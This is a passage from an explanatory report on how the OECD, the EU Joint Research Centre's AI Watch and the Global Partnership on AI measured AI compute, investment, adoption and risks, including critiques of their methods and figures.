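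The blueprint includes MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. MLPerf measures the speed of computer systems, though it is easy to mistake for a measure of what AI models can do. The training version measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality. If one system takes ten minutes and another takes twenty, the first is twice as fast, but the resulting models are about equally good because both had to reach the same level. The inference version measures how quickly a system processes inputs with a trained model. The OECD lists MLPerf under both the supply of compute and innovation, which is reasonable for a test of hardware.

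None of the blueprint's three dimensions covers what AI models can do. Stanford University's AI Index includes the performance of leading models in fields such as language and vision, but the OECD lists this alongside patents, university courses and legislation, and classifies the whole index under skills, innovation and policy. Leaving out model performance fits the blueprint's purpose, since the best model available to a French company may come from California, and its test score is a poor measure of computing in France. But a government could carry out the whole blueprint without collecting any model test results.

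A further annex lists eight groups of indicators that the experts were still discussing. Some, such as the share of supercomputer time spent on AI, would need information from inside data centres. Others, such as the number of times national AI plans mention compute, are easy to collect but weak. The indicators most relevant to frontier models are estimates of the compute needed for training, the average number of parameters (a model's adjustable internal numbers) and whether the creators of the most advanced systems work in the public or private sector. These describe the size and origin of AI systems but don't measure their abilities. The OECD acknowledged that data for many of the indicators might not be public or available by country.

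### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, put one part of the blueprint into practice. The team included Caira, who had led the blueprint's drafting. They concentrated on the public cloud, computing services that anyone can rent, and left out government supercomputers and companies' private clusters. Small firms and universities depend on public cloud compute, and cloud companies have to tell potential customers what they offer and where.

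The method has four steps:

1. Choose the providers. The 2025 version covers nine, which together account for over 70% of world spending on public cloud services, according to an OECD article on the method.
2. List each provider's cloud regions. A region is a group of connected data centres in one area, and customers choose a region when they rent computing.
3. Record which types of AI chip each region offers, using the providers' websites and customer interfaces.
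4. Add up the results by country, and separate countries with chips suited to training from those with chips suited only to running finished models and those with none.

The published results come from a pilot in October 2023, when Lehdonvirta and colleagues examined six American and Chinese providers. They looked for five Nvidia GPU models and found three: the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023). They treated the A100 and H100 as suitable for training and the V100 as more suitable for inference.

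| Country | Cloud regions | With any of these GPUs | With A100s | With H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| Japan | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 48 | 9 |

As in the Top500, China is ahead in number and the United States is ahead in power. American export controls explain much of the difference, because they prevented Chinese providers from buying H100s and stopped their purchases of A100s. Of the 39 economies with cloud regions, 17 had chips suitable for training, 13 had only V100s, and nine had none of the GPUs in the study. Among OECD members, 13 had chips suitable for training, four (Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey) had chips suited only to running models, and 21 had neither.

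Developers in a country in the lowest group can still have access to compute. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers could usually send their training work to American data centres with little loss of performance, which is one reason providers had not copied their largest clusters elsewhere. Distance matters more for services such as voice assistants, where users notice delays, which may explain why older chips were more widely spread. The stronger argument for counting compute by location is that a government can inspect a data centre on its own territory, and could require checks before a training run begins there, but has much less legal power over one abroad.

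The pilot counted only public cloud compute, so it missed some large systems. It found one cloud region in Finland, with no GPUs, and therefore listed Finland among the countries with no AI compute, even though the town of Kajaani hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. The count also omits company clusters, some of which are much larger than LUMI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of a plan involving 340,000 of Nvidia's H100s and A100s, none of which would affect the count unless Meta rented them out through one of the providers covered. The pilot also excluded Google's own AI chips, which probably made up a significant share of the world's AI compute.

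The amount of compute that the cloud count misses may be growing. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank CNAS, found that infrastructure such as data centres, supercomputers and GPU clusters made up 59% of the national projects it tracks. More infrastructure projects appeared in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The cloud count would include a government-owned cluster only if a commercial provider offered it to the public.

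### From regions to availability zones

The OECD has since automated the count and made it more detailed. Its software queries seven providers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba) through the interfaces that customers' programs use. Huawei, which was in the pilot, is due to join in a later update, as are Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist in AI computing. The unit is now the availability zone, a subdivision of a region that may contain one or more data centres. The OECD sorts chips into four tiers:

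- Tier 1 chips can train models, fine-tune them (adapt a trained model with further training) and run them.
- Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run models.
- Tier 3 chips can only run them.
- Tier 4 chips are unsuitable for AI.

A zone receives the tier of its best chip, and zones without GPUs form a separate category. A zone with a handful of Tier 1 chips therefore has the same rating as one with tens of thousands. Tier 1 is very broad, since it includes both Nvidia's A40 from 2020 and the far more powerful B300. The classification also has at least one inconsistency, because Google's TPU v3 appears in both Tier 1 and Tier 2.

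For each country, the OECD divides the number of zones in a tier by the country's total number of zones. This share can fall even when a country loses no AI compute. For example, if a country has two zones and one is in Tier 1, its Tier 1 share is 50%. If a provider then opens two more zones for ordinary web hosting, the share falls to 25%. A government should therefore look at the number of zones as well as the share. The OECD also advises caution when comparing different versions of the data, because providers often change what they offer.

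The most important omission is the number of chips. The public interfaces don't give it, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues couldn't get it from the ten experts they interviewed, three of whom worked for large cloud companies. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so exact numbers would probably make the concentration look greater. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* instead tracked clusters of A100s, which comes closer to measuring quantity, but only for the clusters its researchers could identify. The OECD plans to add energy consumption and estimates of data centre capacity. Electricity use is a sensible proxy for scale, but it doesn't show how much of a data centre's work is AI.

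The count also can't show who uses the chips. One Tier 1 zone might serve thousands of small customers while another is used for months to train a single frontier model. Ownership also matters because an American provider's data centre in Japan is subject to some American laws as well as Japanese ones. A June 2025 study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), examined control by territory, provider and chip maker.

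### Compute and model capability

Compute helps make models more capable. The OECD calls it a driver of AI systems' improvement and cites estimates that the compute needed to train leading systems has grown by a factor of hundreds of thousands since 2012. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) also links better hardware to more complex models. The blueprint also cites research on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall fairly steadily as developers add compute, data and parameters.

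But the same compute can produce very different models. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 paper the blueprint cites, trained a model with 70 billion parameters on about the same compute as an earlier one with 280 billion. The smaller model performed better on most tests because they had trained it on more text. Better methods can also reduce the compute needed for a given result. The OECD mentions researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the start-up MosaicML who trained neural networks up to seven times faster by changing the algorithms. A developer that achieved the full gain on a large model could train it with about a seventh of the computing time, and a national inventory of chips would show no change.

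The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that large language models have continued to improve while prices have fallen. Efficiency is one likely reason for the lower prices, although competition between developers also pushes them down.

Even an exact figure for the compute used to train a model would leave its particular abilities uncertain. Scaling laws predict a model's average error over a large body of text, and a small improvement in that average could come with a large improvement at finding security flaws in software, or with none. Ganguli and colleagues, whose 2022 work the blueprint cites, described this combination of predictable overall progress and surprising specific abilities.

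Compute figures are more useful for ruling things out. If the largest cluster in a country had 500 GPUs, nobody could realistically train a frontier model there, although its companies could still rent a larger cluster abroad. A government would need to know the size of its largest clusters to draw even that conclusion, but the OECD's cloud data cover only the types of chip on offer.

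## How the Joint Research Centre mapped AI activity and adoption in Europe

AI Watch, which the Joint Research Centre ran from 2018 to 2022, looked mainly at the organisations that develop AI, the money that goes into it and the public bodies that use it. Official statistics were little help because AI cuts across industries and had no standard classification (Joint Research Centre, 2020). So the Centre's staff first had to decide what to count as AI, and many of their later figures depend on that decision.

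### A definition made of keywords

According to the *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020), the staff started from the definition written by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. They then studied 55 documents from 1955 to 2019 that define AI from the viewpoint of policy, research or industry, and ran text-analysis software over a large body of AI literature to find its characteristic terms. The Joint Research Centre published the result, a short taxonomy of AI's branches with a list of keywords for them, in *AI WATCH. Defining Artificial Intelligence*.

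With a list like this, a program can search millions of patent descriptions for terms such as "neural network", which it could not do with a philosophical definition of AI. But, like the keyword searches behind the OECD's investment data, it finds only text that uses the listed terms. It may miss a firm that uses image recognition to spot cracked tiles and calls it "quality control". The list also dates quickly, since one drawn from documents that end in 2019 could not include the terms that spread with generative AI after 2022.

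The second edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, added the legal definition from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Lawyers need the legal definition to determine which products the Act covers, while statisticians need the other definition to find documents.

### Counting the players

For its world map of AI, the Centre collected descriptions of firms whose main business is AI, papers from leading AI and robotics conferences, and patent applications. Staff identified and located the organisation behind each record, and called each of these firms, research institutes and government bodies a "player". Software then sorted the activities by topic into nine areas, such as computer vision and autonomous robotics.

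The first map covered 2009 to 2018. The European Commission reported about 34,000 players, found in close to 58,000 documents. An update in the Joint Research Centre's *EU in the global Artificial Intelligence landscape* extended the period to 2020 and raised the total to 44,600:

| | Players | Share of world total | Players per €1 billion of GDP | Activities per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13,762 | 31% | 0.79 | 1.84 |
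| China | 11,381 | 26% | 0.62 | 6.43 |
| EU (27 countries) | 5,932 | 13% | 0.34 | 1.40 |
| United Kingdom | 3,178 | 7% | 0.98 | 1.25 |

The Centre also calculated what each country specialises in, by dividing an area's share of the country's AI activities by its share of the world's. Autonomous robotics made up 7.4% of the EU's activities and 2.1% of the world's, a ratio of 3.5, which was one of the highest for robotics. The ratio works well for large economies, but in a small country with few AI activities, a handful of robotics papers can produce a high ratio.

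The main weakness is that the count ignores firm size. Righi, Pineda León and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *AI Watch Index 2021* that a small start-up and a multinational each count as one player. This probably overstates AI activity in countries with many small firms, and the Centre notes that AI firms are on average larger in China than in the United States or the EU.

Another problem with the comparison with China is that the Centre found Chinese players mostly through patents. More than 80% of China's AI firms were on the list because they had filed at least one AI patent application, while most American and European firms were there because they sell AI products or services. Chinese governments had subsidised AI patenting, and Righi and colleagues cite several studies that found Chinese patents to be of lower average quality. They conclude that China's AI sector may be smaller than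 it looks. But they also had trouble getting reliable business information on Chinese companies, so they may have missed firms that sell AI without patenting it. The two errors work in opposite directions, and the data can't show which is larger.

Counting participants in EU-funded research projects as players adds 5,402 to the EU's total, almost doubling it. Only 8% of all project participants appeared anywhere else in the data, such as in a patent or a conference paper. The Centre sensibly left the projects out of its international comparisons, since most other countries' organisations had no access to them.

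Brexit also changed the EU's figures, because the United Kingdom had about 35% of all players in the former EU of 28 countries, according to counts by Righi and colleagues. One passage in their index report overstates this share as more than half.

### Estimating investment

AI Watch's investment figures combine national accounts with an estimate of AI's share in each kind of spending. The method has two steps. Staff first collected economy-wide spending on ten items, including the pay of computing specialists, corporate training, research and development (R&D), software and hardware. They then multiplied each amount by an "AI intensity coefficient" and added up the results:

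AI investment = sum of (spending on each item × AI's estimated share of that item)

The shares came mostly from patents, publications and university courses. For example, AI accounted for 1.31% of the world's patent applications in information and communication technology, so the staff counted 1.31% of all spending on hardware, software and telecommunications equipment as AI investment. They would credit a country that spent €10 billion on software with €131 million of AI software, regardless of what its firms had bought. For computing specialists' pay, they used AI's share of the specialists in each country, which ranged from 0% to 4.54%.

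The last of these estimates, which the European Commission published in 2022, put AI investment in the EU in 2020 at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion, two thirds of it private. The lower figure uses patent and publication shares from 2000 to 2018, and the higher one uses shares from 2010 to 2018, when AI was more common. The range therefore reflects only the choice of dates. The much larger uncertainty is whether patents are a good guide to spending, since a bank that subscribes to a fraud-detection service, for example, is investing in AI without patenting anything.

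Two problems in the data affect individual countries. Some coefficients are zero, and the Commission says that in most of these cases the real value was unavailable, so the method counted unknown spending as no spending. Ireland has the opposite problem: its estimated AI investment grew by 208% in 2019, and by 2020 it ranked third in the EU, behind France and Germany, with just over €2 billion. Multinationals had moved assets and sales revenue to their Irish subsidiaries, and the national accounts recorded some of this as investment in Ireland.

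The estimates also changed considerably between editions. The Joint Research Centre (2021) put investment in 2019 at €7.9–9 billion. A year later, the Commission reported that the 2020 total was €2.1–3.5 billion higher than that of 2019, which implies €10.6–12.5 billion for 2019, more than a third above the earlier estimate. The later edition added publications to the patents used to estimate AI's share of R&D, on the reasonable ground that much AI research can't be patented.

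The OECD and the Commission have since produced a successor, *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025). It uses the same two steps and nearly the same ten items, and estimates AI investment in the EU at €257 billion in 2023, with a range of €220–294 billion. That is 16 to 20 times AI Watch's estimate for 2020.

AI spending grew quickly in those three years, but hardly by that much. R&D alone went from about €4.8 billion in the old estimate to about €33 billion in the new one. At least part of the jump comes from the coefficients. AI Watch had used worldwide patent shares for most items, while the OECD's *Measuring AI investment*, which calls the method experimental, lists shares calculated separately for each country. Fonteneau and colleagues themselves warn against readily comparing AI Watch's estimates with those of other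 studies, because definitions, methods and data differ so much.

This matters for policy because the EU has a target of €20 billion a year by 2030. By AI Watch's method, the EU had reached 64–80% of the target in 2020. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* describes the target as "largely met" in 2023, although the total was nearly 13 times the target. The Commission set the target in 2018, before anyone had settled what to count towards it, so whether Europe has met it depends mostly on the definition. The OECD noted in 2026 that statisticians had still not agreed on how to define AI investment as a separate category of asset.

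### The AI Watch Index

The AI Watch Index brought these results together with data on trade, standards, education and the diversity of researchers. It has 22 indicators in five groups: the global landscape, industry, R&D, technology and society. Staff initially considered combining the indicators into one or more overall scores, but the 2021 edition presents them separately. This avoids the disputes over weights that the OECD.AI Index raises. One indicator tracks published scores on five AI benchmarks. AI Watch also built an online platform on this subject, the AIcollaboratory.

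The indicators provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. At least eight of them draw on the same database of players, patents and papers, so the large number of Chinese patents affects the counts of players and firms, the areas of specialisation and the network of research partnerships.

Some indicators also measure less than their labels suggest. In the index, the EU has had a "comparative advantage" in industrial robots every year since 1996, but the calculation adds imports to exports. A region that bought all its robots abroad and made none could score just as well. The EU does have large robot makers, so the conclusion may be right, but this indicator is weak evidence for it. The running total of European robotics start-ups still includes those that have closed.

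The Centre's education indicators cover only university programmes taught at least partly in English. Staff found AI content in 30.4% of these master's programmes in Slovakia, and in none of the bachelor's programmes in Slovenia, Croatia, Bulgaria or Luxembourg. The Slovak figure is high because the search found few master's programmes there. An AI degree taught only in Slovenian would not have been counted. Earlier checks by the Centre found that the restriction to English had a limited effect overall, but it may still matter a great deal in a small country.

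### Public services and national strategies

To find out how governments use AI, Joint Research Centre staff collected publicly available descriptions of projects, added case studies and discussed them with national officials. In an early presentation, they reported 230 cases in the 27 EU countries, Switzerland, Norway and the United Kingdom. The inventory had grown to 686 cases by 2022, and the Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch later continued it.

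These numbers can't be turned into an adoption rate, because nobody knows how many public bodies the staff would have had to check. The inventory contains projects of any size that somebody publicised and a researcher found, so a police force that keeps its projects secret won't appear in it. The increase from 230 to 686 reflects more searching as well as more use. The Joint Research Centre (2018) accurately describes its published dataset as a list of "selected cases". It is a good place to look for examples, which may be all that officials considering buying a similar system need.

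The reports on national strategies drew on firmer evidence, since governments normally publish their strategies. For the first edition, in February 2020, staff gathered the documents and had each government check its entry. They filled gaps from a policy database that the Commission runs with the OECD, and sorted the measures under five headings: human capital, "from the lab to the market", networking, regulation and infrastructure. Both organisations published the country pages on their websites, with links between the two sites. By the 2021 edition, a joint report with the OECD, 20 of the 27 member states had published a strategy.

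The European Commission wanted the reports to help governments compare their strategies and find opportunities to work together, and they do this well enough. Like the OECD's policy database, they are much less useful for judging results, although the EU's 2018 plan had asked for indicators of the strategies' "success rate".

### Asking firms whether they use AI

AI Watch never produced its own adoption rate for European firms. It planned to follow selected industries through text analysis, partnerships with trade associations and repeated studies of the same companies. Desruelle and colleagues state that this method was not meant to be statistically robust. Governments had to survey a large sample of firms to get an overall figure.

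In such surveys, firms report which of several listed AI technologies they use. A firm that uses at least one counts as an AI user, and statisticians weight the answers so that the sample matches the country's firms by size and industry. The results can differ widely. The polling company Ipsos surveyed firms for the Commission in early 2020 and found that 42% used AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the figure for 2021 at 8%.

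| | Ipsos for the Commission | Eurostat |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2021 |
| Firms using AI | 42% | 8% |
| Firms in the sample | 9,640 | about 150,000 |
| Smallest firms included | 5 employees | 10 employees |
| AI technologies listed | 10 | 7 |
| Collected by | telephone interviewers | national statistical offices |

Both numbers correctly reflect what firms answered. AI use can't have collapsed within a year, and Eurostat's own figure for 2020, from a shorter list of technologies, was 7%. Chance doesn't explain the difference either, because with 9,640 firms the margin of error from random sampling is only about one percentage point.

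Firm size makes the gap harder to explain. Large firms use AI more often than small ones, so Ipsos, which included firms with five to nine employees, should have found a lower rate than Eurostat. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, Eurostat found only 28% using AI in 2021, so no mix of its small, medium and large firms could produce 42%. Industry coverage may explain a little of the difference, because Ipsos also interviewed organisations in fields such as health and education, which Eurostat leaves out.

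The remaining differences are in the questions and the people who answered them. Ipsos listed broad business purposes, such as optimising processes or equipment, detecting anomalies, and forecasting. Many firms do these things with ordinary software, and a manager on the telephone could easily say yes without knowing whether the software contained AI. Eurostat's list focuses more on specific techniques, such as text mining, speech recognition and image recognition, although it also includes automated workflows.

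When a survey asks about many technologies, small errors on each one can add up to a large error in the share of firms using at least one. Suppose that no firm used AI, but that 5% of firms mistakenly said yes for each of ten technologies. If the mistakes were independent, the share of firms with at least one yes would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The actual effect would be smaller, because the same confused or optimistic manager makes several of the mistakes. But the Ipsos results show this general pattern, with no single technology much above 13% and a combined figure of 42%.

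Willingness to take part may also have affected the results. Managers who find AI interesting are more likely to accept a telephone interview about it, and weighting by firm size and industry can't correct for this. Eurostat, by contrast, asks about AI in a general survey on computers and the internet, which firms in many countries must answer by law. Its lower figure is better for most purposes, though it may still have been somewhat too low because some firms use AI inside purchased software without knowing it.

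Eurostat's rate reached 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. In 2025, 17% of small firms and 55% of large ones used AI, and national rates ranged from about 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The OECD's 2025 figure for its own members is almost the same as Eurostat's, at 20.2%, but the two are not fully independent because the OECD takes its figures for European countries largely from the same surveys.

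Eurostat asked similar questions throughout, so the rise since 2021 is probably real. However, the adoption rate doesn't show how much each firm uses AI.

### After AI Watch

When AI Watch ended in 2022, the European Commission turned to the OECD for part of the work. According to the Commission, the OECD agreed to review how member states had carried out the Coordinated Plan, estimate public and private investment, and study the use of AI in sectors such as agriculture, health and manufacturing. The €257 billion investment estimate came from work under this agreement.

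The review of the plan followed in November 2025. The OECD sent a questionnaire to the 27 governments between July and October 2024, and all replied. It then interviewed officials from 23, filled some gaps with its own research, and asked each government to check the note on its country. The information runs to December 2024, with a few later updates.

By then 24 member states had adopted national AI strategies and the other three were preparing theirs. Only 12 of the 27 had a dedicated budget with specific amounts. The rest paid for AI through individual ministries or wider digital programmes. Without a dedicated budget, a country's AI spending is hard to track, though not necessarily low. This difficulty is one reason the investment estimates have to rely on patents and national accounts.

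The OECD went further than AI Watch's early reports by asking about implementation. More than half of the governments said that they had evaluated their strategies, but relatively few had published the results, so outsiders cannot check most of these evaluations. The depth of the answers also varied greatly between countries. This makes the review's counts, such as the 91 initiatives on AI in the public sector that 24 countries reported, less reliable, because a government that answers in more detail will appear more active. National authorities told the OECD that they found the plan's goals valuable but wanted more practical guidance on how to reach them.

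The review also found that few member states systematically track AI courses and graduates. This gap affects the investment figures because the estimates for skills, the largest part of the €257 billion, use the share of AI courses and specialists in each country as coefficients.

In October 2025 the Commission launched its Apply AI Strategy, which promotes the use of AI in important industries and the public sector. The strategy includes a European AI observatory to track AI's development, impact and trends by sector. The OECD expects its investment estimates to be one of the observatory's main sources of data, so a version of AI Watch's two-step method will continue there. The Joint Research Centre is also monitoring adoption again. The European Commission's *AI uptake*, a November 2025 page, describes work that "builds on the proven methodologies" of AI Watch, including maps of firms,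 research, investment and networks, along with studies of fields such as education.

The mapping work does not involve testing AI models, which the Centre now supports separately under the AI Act. The observatory's more immediate difficulty is delay, as the investment estimates published in September 2025 cover 2023. The OECD plans to add 2024 and 2025 only once the underlying national data are complete.

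## How the Global Partnership on AI produced its work

GPAI left most of its work to outside experts, whereas the OECD and the Joint Research Centre relied heavily on their own staff to measure AI. The experts ran projects, gathered evidence and published conclusions in their own names. Their work ranged from interviews with warehouse workers to a proposal for regulating chatbots, partly because GPAI's founders had never settled the experts' role.

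### From climate panel to partnership

Canada and France took their idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists review published research for governments and do no research of their own. Under a French government draft outline, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, participating countries would have committed to "consider and advance the observations and conclusions" of the panel. GPAI kept the draft's steering committee, with seats for industry, scientists and civil society, and its annual meeting of experts.

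Andrew Wyckoff, a former senior OECD official, writes in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) that every G7 member except the United States supported the panel when Canada and France proposed it to the leaders in Biarritz. In his account, Canada and France saw it partly as a check on the American free-market approach to AI. The United States joined in 2020, hoping to shape the new body and build a coalition to isolate China. The name changed because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The administration also favoured hosting the partnership at the OECD and basing it on the OECD's AI Principles.

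Wyckoff puts Canada's G7 presidency in 2017 and France's in 2018, but they were in 2018 and 2019, and he himself later refers to the G7 summit of 2019. His dates would put the American objection before December 2018, when Canada and France published the panel's mandate. The mistake doesn't affect his main argument.

The compromise with Washington left the experts' role unclear. According to Wyckoff, the experts expected to make policy recommendations and take part in international policymaking. The United States and some large European countries insisted that policy belonged to officials meeting at bodies like the OECD, and that GPAI should provide practical tools for carrying it out. GPAI's early documents could support either view. In a November 2020 presentation, GPAI (2020) described itself as "project-oriented" and concerned with applied AI, which suggests a focus on practical tools,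 but it also hoped to "shape the global agenda", which suggests a role in policymaking.

### From proposal to report

Member governments met in a ministerial council and, for more regular business, an Executive Council. The Executive Council appointed the experts for renewable three-year terms, according to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal. Experts took part as individuals and didn't have to be citizens of a member country.

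Two national centres ran the work of the four expert groups. CEIMIA in Montreal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the French research institute Inria in Paris supported those on innovation and the future of work. Japan later added a centre in Tokyo. The OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France, but the secretariat did not direct the research.

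A typical project began as an entry in GPAI's annual work plan. Two or three experts led it, with guidance from a project advisory group. They could invite specialists from outside GPAI, and the centres could hire contractors. When the report was ready, the working group agreed to declassify it so that anyone could read it, and the experts often presented it at GPAI's annual summit.

Governments did not have to approve the reports, which carry a disclaimer that they reflect the experts' personal opinions and not necessarily those of GPAI or its members. As a result, experts could take positions that 29 governments would have struggled to agree on, but no government had to act on them.

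### Interviews about AI at work

The future-of-work group started with 27 experts from 15 countries. In their first five months, they wrote a questionnaire and collected 53 examples of AI in companies, according to the OECD's *The Future of Work Working Group*. They asked why a company had introduced the system, whether workers had helped to design it, and how it had affected jobs and working conditions. The experts called their findings exploratory. One was that companies needed to talk more with unions and other worker representatives. In 2021, though, only one of the group's 34 members was a trade union expert.

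That year the group turned the exercise into a standing project, the AI Observation Platform. It recruited and coached students to interview workers in their own areas with a common questionnaire, and paid the students for the cases they collected. Successive teams worked in Europe, Canada, Japan and Mexico. The Mexican students focused on gig workers.

The interviews could reveal things that an adoption survey misses, such as whether a new system makes a job more stressful. But the experts went too far in writing that collection by GPAI would ensure neutral and trustworthy results. Students paid for each case have a reason to interview whoever is easiest to reach, and workers whose employers forbid interviews may never be included, so the cases can't show how common any effect is.

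A related project, AI for Fair Work, produced ten principles for employers after consulting governments, employers and unions. Researchers then worked with Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions, to study two workplaces. At Sama, a company whose workers label AI training data, they reported 24 changes in a year, including a guaranteed living wage and an end to unpaid overtime. These changes are the clearest practical result among these projects, but without a comparison company it is hard to know how many Sama would have made anyway.

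The other study covered Amazon's warehouses in the United Kingdom, where an algorithm sets the pace that many workers must keep. One worker didn't know how Amazon calculated her target, and the researchers had only limited public information about its performance-tracking software. They could describe what it was like to work under the system but could not test whether it measured performance accurately.

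After ChatGPT appeared, the group turned to generative AI. In GPAI's *Generative AI, Jobs, and Policy Response*, experts reviewed recent articles and highlighted 281 million workers, nearly 9% of the world's workforce, whose jobs generative AI might either replace or improve. They also recommended policies, although some governments had wanted to keep that task for themselves.

A later study examined the same question in five Latin American countries through more than 60 interviews with workers, business people and union leaders. Researchers who studied individual tasks had predicted that AI would replace many workers in software development, but the interviewees in that field mostly said it helped them. AI was still far from widespread in the region, so the interviews are weak evidence about what will happen once more firms use it. In all of this work, the experts studied how people experienced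 AI or what other researchers had written about it, and did not test any models.

### A proposal for foundation models

In a July 2023 paper, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), GPAI's responsible AI group proposed a condition for releasing any new state-of-the-art foundation model (a model trained on large amounts of data that developers can adapt to many tasks). The developer would have to show that it could reliably detect the model's output and give the public a free detection tool. The 16 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

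Knott and colleagues described several ways to build a tool that detects AI-generated text. A developer could hide a statistical pattern, or watermark, in the text, or look for features typical of machine writing. It could also log everything the model produces and search the log for matches. The researchers thought the log would better withstand users who paraphrase the text to avoid detection.

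The evidence came from published research and OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 model in 2019. OpenAI and its partners had found that people were bad at recognising GPT-2's text. Software did better, but its accuracy fell as low as 74% for versions of the model customised for a particular subject. On texts of about 200 words, accuracy was around 95%.

Even a detector that is 95% accurate may not be reliable enough. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, with a tool that classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the AI essays but also 45 that students wrote, so about a third of its flags are wrong. Knott and colleagues left open how accurate a detector should have to be and how it should treat text that a person has edited. They did not test any detectors or models. Detecting a model's output is also a separate problem from finding out what the model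 can do.

### Training classifiers on Indian tweets

The same group's work on social media included experiments with models. Companies use AI classifiers to find harmful posts, but each trains its classifier on private examples that outsiders can't inspect. In *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*, Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) tried out an alternative in which members of the public would label a shared set of examples for all platforms in a region.

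In one part of the pilot, 17 people labelled 333 tweets about Indian elections. For each tweet they chose whether a platform should remove it, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or show it to more people. Most annotators considered 15 of the tweets unclassifiable. They all agreed on only 39 of the other 318, and on 243 the furthest-apart answers were two or three steps apart on the four-point scale. At least 11 people judged each tweet, so one unusual answer could produce a large gap, but substantial disagreement was also common in a separate calculation that used all the answers.

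Chakraborti and colleagues saw this disagreement as useful information. They proposed training a classifier to predict how opinion would divide, so that a platform could be more lenient with posts people disagree on. They trained three language models, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on an existing hate speech collection and then fine-tuned them on the new labels.

Ten of the 17 annotators were from West Bengal, and all 17 had a degree or were studying for one, so they were not representative of India's population. Chakraborti and colleagues stress that this was a small pilot to develop methods for a larger study. The three models date from 2019 and were far behind the most advanced models by 2024. The experiments tested whether the public's labels could train a useful classifier, and did not examine what harm people could do with a powerful model.

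### The SAFE project

GPAI's largest response to generative AI was the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) project, part of its 2024 work plan. The G7 had asked GPAI for practical projects on the technology, and the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center treated SAFE as a core initiative. Its *Report on the SAFE Project Plenary Meeting* (2024) describes three tracks of work: the technical safety of large language models, the governance of their data, and artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks).

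A report on the technical and data tracks, *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga et al., 2025), followed. It reviewed how governments' AI safety institutes and developers check models. Its evidence included two sets of tests that British and American institutes had run before the models were released. The institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. They tested OpenAI's o1 on only the first three, and the report notes that they did not explain why they had left out safeguards.

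Cortés and colleagues concluded that these joint tests were the most suitable approach to the main problems of generative AI, but that they depended on developers' willingness to share unreleased models. This concern is well founded, because the institutes had no power to demand access. The report does not compare results from this approach with those from any other, so its claim that the tests were the most suitable approach is harder to assess. Its recommendations also go well beyond the tests, and include closer monitoring of AI agents and protecting human creativity as a human right.

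The remaining track produced an online map of AI risks and possible safeguards. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) describes how researchers reviewed academic and industry literature, sorted it by type of risk and wrote about 80 short articles. A policymaker can look up a risk such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and find links to possible safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (an American non-profit), the Tokyo centre and a school of government in Dubai funded the work. An AI safety institute in Beijing also contributed, although the US government had originally hoped that GPAI would help to isolate China.

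The map is meant to reveal risks that lack safeguards, but a missing link could also mean that nobody has written the article yet. Hodes and Corruble acknowledge that the map is not exhaustive and that it mainly lists safeguards without fully evaluating how well they work. They also could not promise regular updates, which would depend on funding. The published report still has a placeholder where the map's web address should be.

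### Structure, budget and mission

Wyckoff blames GPAI's difficulties partly on its structure, which gave too much control to Canada and France. Their centres oversaw nearly all the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership. He also says that staff left often and that the budget was unstable, because governments find it very hard to give money to another government's centre and GPAI had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small or voluntary. But he considers the mission the most fundamental problem, because the disagreement over policy and tools frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs".

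Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or $25–35 million in total. He doesn't break the figure down. For comparison, GPAI (2024), a paper on the merger, puts a member's contribution to the secretariat at €54,000. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists 29 members before the merger, so the secretariat would have received about €1.6 million if all of them had paid. GPAI as a whole had more money, because Canada, France and Japan paid for their own centres.

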